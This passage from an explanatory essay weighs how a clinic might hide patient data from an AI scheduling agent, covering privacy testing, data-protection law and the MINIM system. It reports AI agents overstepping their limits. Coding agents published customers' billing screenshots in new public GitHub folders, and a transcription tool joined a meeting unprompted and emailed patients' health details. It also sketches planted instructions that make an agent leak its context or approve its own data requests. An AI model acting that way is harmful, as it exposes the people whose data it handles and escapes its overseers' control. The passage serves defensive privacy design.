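This protection makes the answers less accurate. If 20 questions share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.05, and the answers are off by 20 patients on average. An error that size makes the answers useless for a list of 22 patients, but nobody would notice it in a study of 17 million adults, like OpenSAFELY's. For long series of questions, a more careful calculation gives a total ε that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, but it allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

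Differential privacy can't protect Maria Lopez while the agent books her visit, because a booking that hardly depended on her record would be useless. It suits agents that report on many patients. Even for those agents, according to Lahjouji and Colaco, nobody has solved how to combine a privacy budget with access rules and other protections into one guarantee for a whole run.

### A test the clinic could run

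In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows one agent through databases, documents, tools, memory and messages to other agents under a single privacy policy. An agent could pass a separate test for each and still read a value from a database, save it to memory and later send it to another agent. Ogundoyin and Ikram's later study comes closer, since it watches seven channels and checks who receives each value, but it doesn't measure what a recipient could deduce. The clinic therefore has to test its agent on its own kind of work:

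1. List every observer, including the provider, the insurer, the scheduling add-on and later users of the agent's memory. Write down what each may learn, and decide in advance how large an advantage would be unacceptable.
2. Record everything each observer receives, with sizes and times. Search it for raw values first, since this is cheap and any match is a clear failure.
3. Write 200 pairs of invented records. In half, change only the hidden field. In the other half, change everything that would normally follow from it, and ask a nurse whether both patients are believable. Add some pairs of identical records, on which the attacker should do no better than chance.
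4. Run the agent five times on each record, in random order. For the 200 pairs this makes 2,000 runs. At 6.3 seconds each, the time that ToolFence measured for an undefended agent, they would take three and a half hours.
5. Train one attacker per observer on half the pairs of each kind and test it on the rest. Give a baseline attacker only the public facts.
6. Report both success rates, the leakage in bits and the margin of error, separately for the two kinds of pair. Runs on the same pair resemble each other, so calculate the margin from the number of pairs.
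7. Repeat the test over 20 linked sessions with the memory switched on. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) offers a simple measure for this: the share of a user's attributes, out of a fixed list of 24, that a model can infer from the accumulated record.
8. Count how many bookings the agent completed correctly, because an agent that does nothing leaks nothing.

The clinic should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the tools or the visible fields. A new column for "usual appointment length" could let the agent infer the diagnosis even if the diagnosis itself stays hidden.

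## The case for and against withholding data from agents

Knowing how to hide Maria Lopez's record from an agent doesn't tell the clinic whether it should. The usual argument for hiding it goes like this:

1. Agents can disclose what they hold, by mistake or because an attacker tricks them.
2. They can't disclose what they don't hold.
3. Many tasks don't need the raw values.
4. So organisations should withhold raw values by default.

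Each premise is mostly true, but the exceptions matter, and the conclusion also depends on costs that none of the premises mentions.

### Testing the premises

AI agents have disclosed private data without being attacked, while only trying to do what developers asked. *PixelLeak*, a report published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations that ended up on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that developers had asked coding agents to change a program and show reviewers what it looked like before and after. A person would have dragged the screenshots into a browser, but the agents worked in a text terminal, and GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images to a proposed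 change. The agents instead created new public project folders, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Some of the screenshots showed customers' billing records.

The case shows that such disclosures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled without publishing them. In a simulation by Cyberhaven, a company that sells data security, agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). But the tasks involved publishing material, which most office work doesn't, so the simulation doesn't establish how often disclosures happen either.

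Withholding customer data would have prevented part of the GitHub leak. If the developers had tested their programs on invented customers, the agents would have published invented billing records. But the screenshots also showed unreleased features, and the agents couldn't have worked on those without access to them. A rule against creating public folders would have stopped the whole leak without withholding any data from the agents.

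Agents can also disclose data they were never shown. Agents in Millstone and colleagues' trials worked out hidden email addresses, and an agent that holds only [DIAGNOSIS_1] can still have the resolver send the diagnosis to the wrong person. But an agent can't copy out a value it has neither read nor deduced, and this protects patients. If a planted instruction makes the agent post everything in its context on a website, the attacker gets [DATE_1] instead of a birth date.

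There is good evidence that many tasks don't need raw values. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measures how much sensitive detail can be hidden from a model without spoiling its answer. On open-ended requests from real chat users, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the sensitive items and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%. The smallest model tested could do without only 19.3%. More capable models apparently cope better with missing details, so the case for withholding data may strengthen as models improve.

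These figures show what is possible for someone who can compare the answers afterwards, but the clinic has to decide what to hide beforehand. Chat users also include many details unrelated to their question, whereas a clinic's booking tool can be designed to return only relevant fields.

Even if all three premises were true without exception, withholding would still need to be worth its price. Suppose that hiding a field lowers the chance of a harmful disclosure by *p* per booking, and that such a disclosure does harm *h*. Suppose it also raises the chance of a botched booking by *q*, at a cost of *k*. The clinic should hide the field if:

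*p* × *h* > *q* × *k*

For Maria Lopez's email address, *q* is close to zero because the agent can work just as well with a reference to it, so the clinic should hide the address even if a leak is very unlikely. For the doctor's notes, *q* is large when the agent has to decide which patients can wait, and *k* may include a patient losing their sight.

The clinic won't know these numbers for most fields, so it needs a default. One reason to withhold by default is that the clinic can reveal a value later but can't take one back. This is a good reason when the agent can stop and ask, or when a delay is harmless. It is a weaker reason when the agent might silently put an urgent patient at the end of the queue, because that can't be undone either.

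### What the law requires

Data protection law in the EU and Britain makes a version of this argument binding. Under the principle of data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. That wording appears in ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agents by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Because the data must be adequate, an organisation can also break the rule by using too little. A clinic that hides the notes to comply, but still lets its agent rank patients by urgency, may be violating the principle.

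HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, has a "minimum necessary" standard. According to the US health department's explanation, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a clinic must take reasonable steps to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum needed for the purpose. It must also identify which people or classes of people need access, to which types of information and under what conditions. It can handle routine disclosures under a standard protocol but must review unusual ones individually.

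The standard doesn't apply when a clinic discloses information to a health care provider for treatment. The clinic can therefore send Maria Lopez's whole record to the doctor who takes over her appointment, but not to her insurer for a coverage check. The exception probably doesn't cover what the clinic sends to the company that runs the model, because that company doesn't treat patients.

HHS last revised this explanation in 2003, and it doesn't mention software that reads records. The clinic could reasonably treat its agent like a receptionist and give it the fields a receptionist would need. Even so, the standard is hard to apply to automated systems. Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025) reports that some public health staff struggle to comply when their systems exchange records automatically.

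Regulators have begun to address agents directly. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI* lists four publications between November 2025 and March 2026, from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the British (ICO), Spanish and Turkish authorities. The ICO says organisations need a justifiable reason to give an agent access to information, and should not do so "just because it might be useful in the future". The measures it expects as part of good governance include masking, system permissions and tools for observing what agents do. It also suggests that agents could ask a person for permission before opening personal data.

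*Agentic artificial intelligence*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), applies data minimisation to each step of a job as well as to the job as a whole. When an agent answers an email, the step that checks the grammar shouldn't process the recipient's name. The step that sends the email needs the name but shouldn't analyse the text. A clinic can do this by using references in place of the data, or by giving each step its own tool.

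Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains that the Spanish guidance also borrows a "rule of 2" from cybersecurity. Under this rule, a system without safeguards is unacceptable if it processes uncontrolled information automatically, has access to sensitive information and acts automatically. The clinic's agent does all three if it reads emails from outside, opens patient records and sends messages by itself. The clinic could comply by hiding the sensitive fields or by having a person approve each message.

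None of these documents requires a clinic to hide a particular field from an agent, and they leave open the hardest question, what "necessary" means. For example, they don't settle whether the doctor's notes are necessary if the agent books correctly 97% of the time with them and 95% without them. Some organisations the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may open. Others preferred broad access, because context helps an agent learn and perform better. The ICO concedes that nobody yet knows which technical measures will let agents perform well while using data properly.

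Agents also make the question harder to answer in advance. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three difficulties: working out which data a request in ordinary language needs, keeping irrelevant data out of the agent's reasoning, and setting the agent's permissions before anyone knows what the job will involve. For example, a request to "sort out Tuesday's patients" might need five data fields or fifty.

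### The wrong patient

Suppose someone has filed a referral letter for one Maria Lopez in the record of another patient with the same name. A receptionist who reads the birth dates on the letter and the record will probably notice the mistake. An agent that sees only [DATE] in both places will book the second woman for an examination meant for the first.

Better stand-ins solve this version of the problem. If the software gives each different birth date its own stand-in, the agent can see that [DATE_1] in the record differs from [DATE_2] in the letter. A program at the clinic can also compare the name, birth date and member number in every letter with those in the record, and will do this more reliably than an agent reading the letter for another reason.

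But the letter may have no birth date and instead describe a pregnancy, which any reader would find odd in the record of a 65-year-old. Programmers won't have written a check for every such oddity. An agent that reads the whole record can catch some of them, but it can't if the text is withheld.

If a clinic's agent books appointments without seeing the referral letters, it can't notice contradictions in them. The clinic can accept this if a nurse reads the letters anyway. If nobody else would read them, the clinic should let the agent read them or have a model on its own computers check them for contradictions.

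### The harmful task

An agent that can't read its material may also be unable to tell that a task is harmful. A user might give it 300 rows, each with a placeholder such as [NAME_41] and a score from 1 to 10, and ask it to sort them and mark the lowest 30. If the user doesn't explain why, the agent can't tell whether the rows are entries in a baking competition or employees scored on their loyalty to the boss, the lowest 30 of whom will lose their jobs.

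Showing the agent the names would seldom help. A list of three hundred bakers' names looks much like a list of three hundred employees' names. The names would be a warning only in special cases, for example if they all belonged to one ethnic group or to well-known journalists. The agent's main problem is that it doesn't know what the list is for, and it can ask the user. The user may lie, but the names would rarely reveal the lie. An agent that demanded a reason for every sorted list would be tiresome, so it should ask when the next step would affect the people on the list, such as sending them letters.

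Agents do some work that spreadsheets already do with no check on its purpose, such as sorting names. But they also take over work from clerks, and a clerk who understood what a list was for could refuse to sort it.

The objection is much stronger when the hidden part is free text. If the user asks the agent to send [LETTER_1] to all 300 people, the letter could be an invitation or a threat, and hiding it removes the best evidence of which it is. A clinic can have a model inside its trust boundary screen such letters. This screening doesn't help if the user controls the boundary and hides the text so that the agent won't object. An agent should be reluctant to send a text to many people unless it has examined the text itself or has reason to trust a check that did.

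### False assurance and cheaper protection

Staff who believe that software hides all personal data may become careless about what they give an agent. The GitHub leak shows how this could go wrong. As Heaton points out, scanners that catch passwords in code don't look inside pictures, and 93% of the cases were in folders under employees' personal usernames, which company checks didn't cover. A clinic with an excellent text detector would likewise miss personal data in any screenshots its agent took.

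People can trust the protection too much, which is a reason to test it and tell staff what it misses. They can also trust a contract too much, so this risk doesn't justify going without the protection. The AEPD warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

A more practical objection is that other protections are cheaper. Salesforce chose contracts, access limits and in-house hosting over masking for its agents. This is a sensible choice for a company worried mainly about the provider, and an enclave might be too.

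However, the AEPD notes that online services often change their contract terms unilaterally, so a customer has to keep checking them. Neither contracts nor in-house hosting would stop an agent from emailing a diagnosis to an employer. Access limits can, but they work by withholding data. If an agent may not open the diagnosis field, the clinic has hidden the diagnosis from it. The dispute is then about which fields to hide and how, and leaving out a field that no step needs takes less work than any detector.

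### Contesting a decision

Suppose the agent moves Maria Lopez's visit back by six weeks and she wants to know why. The log shows that the agent weighed [NOTE_1] against [NOTE_2]. If the clinic has deleted the table of stand-ins, nobody can reconstruct what those notes contained. If the clinic used surrogate values instead, the log may even record a false reason, such as that she lives hundreds of miles away.

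The ICO says people have a right to know about important automated decisions, to contest them and to ask for a human to intervene. Changing an appointment may not be important enough to count, but refusing a benefit or loan would be.

Hiding data can also make a decision easier to check, because the log records exactly which facts the agent had. If the notes were hidden, Maria Lopez can argue that the agent had no basis for judging her visit less urgent. But the clinic then has to keep the table for as long as a patient may complain, which conflicts with deleting it early to protect her privacy. The clinic could store the table separately and let only the person who handles complaints open it.

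### Disclosure on request

Between showing everything and hiding everything, the clinic can hide fields by default and reveal them when a task needs them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, automate this decision for agents that operate websites and apps. Their program runs on the user's device and sees each screen as a list of elements, such as buttons, text fields and notifications. A small trained model gives every element two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is for the current task. The program then applies a fixed rule:

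- If necessity is below 1, remove the element.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, abstract it, which means replacing the sensitive content with a placeholder but leaving the element in place.
- Otherwise, keep it unchanged.

On the clinic's booking screen, the program might keep the "Book" button, replace the birth date with a more general description, and remove a pop-up about another patient's blood test.

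The test used 662 combinations of a screen and a task, from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages to which the researchers had added invented secrets such as login codes. In the table, exposure means sensitive content that the task didn't need, as a share of what the agent would see on the full screen:

| Rule | Necessary elements left | Necessary buttons and fields left | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
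| Show everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go by necessity alone | 94.5% | 97.3% | 20.3% |
| MINIM | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.10% |
| MINIM, but remove instead of abstracting | 90.5% | 96.5% | 9.89% |
| MINIM, but show instead of abstracting | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.14% |

MINIM left about 12% of the elements on the screen. Seven general models that scored the same elements without special training exposed about two to three times as much, and the largest exposed the most.

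The last two rows can't show how much privacy abstraction adds. Showing the same elements in full raised exposure by only 0.04 points, but the measure counts only content that the task doesn't need, and the program abstracts content that it considers necessary. The test also counts an abstracted element as left in place, so a login code that reads [REDACTED] counts as a success, although the agent couldn't log in with it unless a resolver supplied the real code. The paper reports which elements are left in place, but not whether an agent finished the task.

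MINIM also doesn't address attackers who plant instructions. It doesn't add up what the provider learns over many screens either, so a clinic that used it would still need a limit on how much the provider learns in total.

### Who should approve a request

In MINIM, a local program decides what the agent can see before the screen's contents leave the device, so the agent never requests data. In other designs, the agent requests a field and someone has to respond.

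The agent shouldn't approve its own requests, since a planted instruction that makes it ask for the patient list would also make it approve the request. HIPAA lets a clinic rely on certain requesters, including other health care organisations and some professionals, to judge what data they need, but agents are not among them.

The receptionist could approve the agent's requests for data instead, but she wants the job finished and will soon click "allow" without reading. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* argues that routine click-to-consent overrides data minimisation and encourages organisations to use more data. The patient has the most at stake, but she can't answer questions all day about a booking she expects the clinic to handle.

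A second model is faster. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that asks GPT-4o whether the task needs each personal detail in a tool call, then removes the unnecessary ones. This adds about 0.8 seconds per call. But the approving model, like a detector, has to read the raw values, so the clinic would have to run it on its own computers.

HIPAA's distinction between routine and unusual disclosures suggests a better way to divide the work. Someone responsible for patient data writes down which requests are routine, such as whether a patient will be 65 on the day of the visit, and ordinary software answers those. All other requests go to a human reviewer. Suppose the clinic makes 1,000 bookings a week, each with three requests, and 5% of the requests are unusual. That leaves 150 a week, or 30 per working day, which at a minute each takes half an hour a day. The reviewer should see the field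 requested, the step that needs it and the reason. The AEPD's criteria for human supervision suit this role well. The reviewer needs the authority to refuse, the training and information to judge, and freedom from pressure to approve, so a nurse whose own bookings are waiting wouldn't be ideal.

### Four policies for the clinic

The clinic's doctor is still away on Tuesday, and 22 patients need new appointments. The clinic could adopt any of four policies:

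| Policy | What the agent can do | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full access under contract | Everything, including judging urgency | Patients, if data leak |
| Hidden by default, disclosed on request | Nearly everything, with some waiting | The clinic, which writes rules and reviews requests |
| References only | Book, check cover and send messages | Nurses, who judge urgency, and patients with unusual records |
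| No agent | Nothing | Receptionists, and patients who wait |

Full access is the cheapest policy to set up, and it leads to the fewest mistakes caused by missing information. But the clinic gets the savings while its patients bear most of the risk, so a clinic that considers only its own budget will choose this policy too often. Fines and lawsuits only partly correct this, because many leaks are never discovered.

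Disclosure on request puts more of the burden on the clinic that chose to use an agent, which seems fair. But a small practice may find the reviewing too expensive, and if the reviewer is careless, the agent effectively has full access, just with a delay.

The agent can do most of Tuesday's work with references alone. A nurse can mark the urgent patients in the list before the agent starts, which might take her twenty minutes. Patients lose out when their records contain something no one thought to check, like the misfiled letter. For routine rebooking, references plus a few approved yes-or-no answers look best to start with. The clinic can add disclosures when it finds that bookings fail without them.

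Doing without an agent avoids its mistakes, but at ten minutes per patient, a receptionist would need nearly four hours to rebook all 22. Some staff will turn to unapproved AI tools instead. Johns Hopkins had to notify 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to one (Diaz, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*, 2026).

Agents from outside an organization can also gain access to its data. A doctor who had left an Ontario hospital in 2023 was still on the invitation list for its meetings about liver patients. In September 2024 he gave an AI transcription tool access to his calendar. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the tool joined a meeting without him and emailed a summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation. This disclosed the health details of seven patients.
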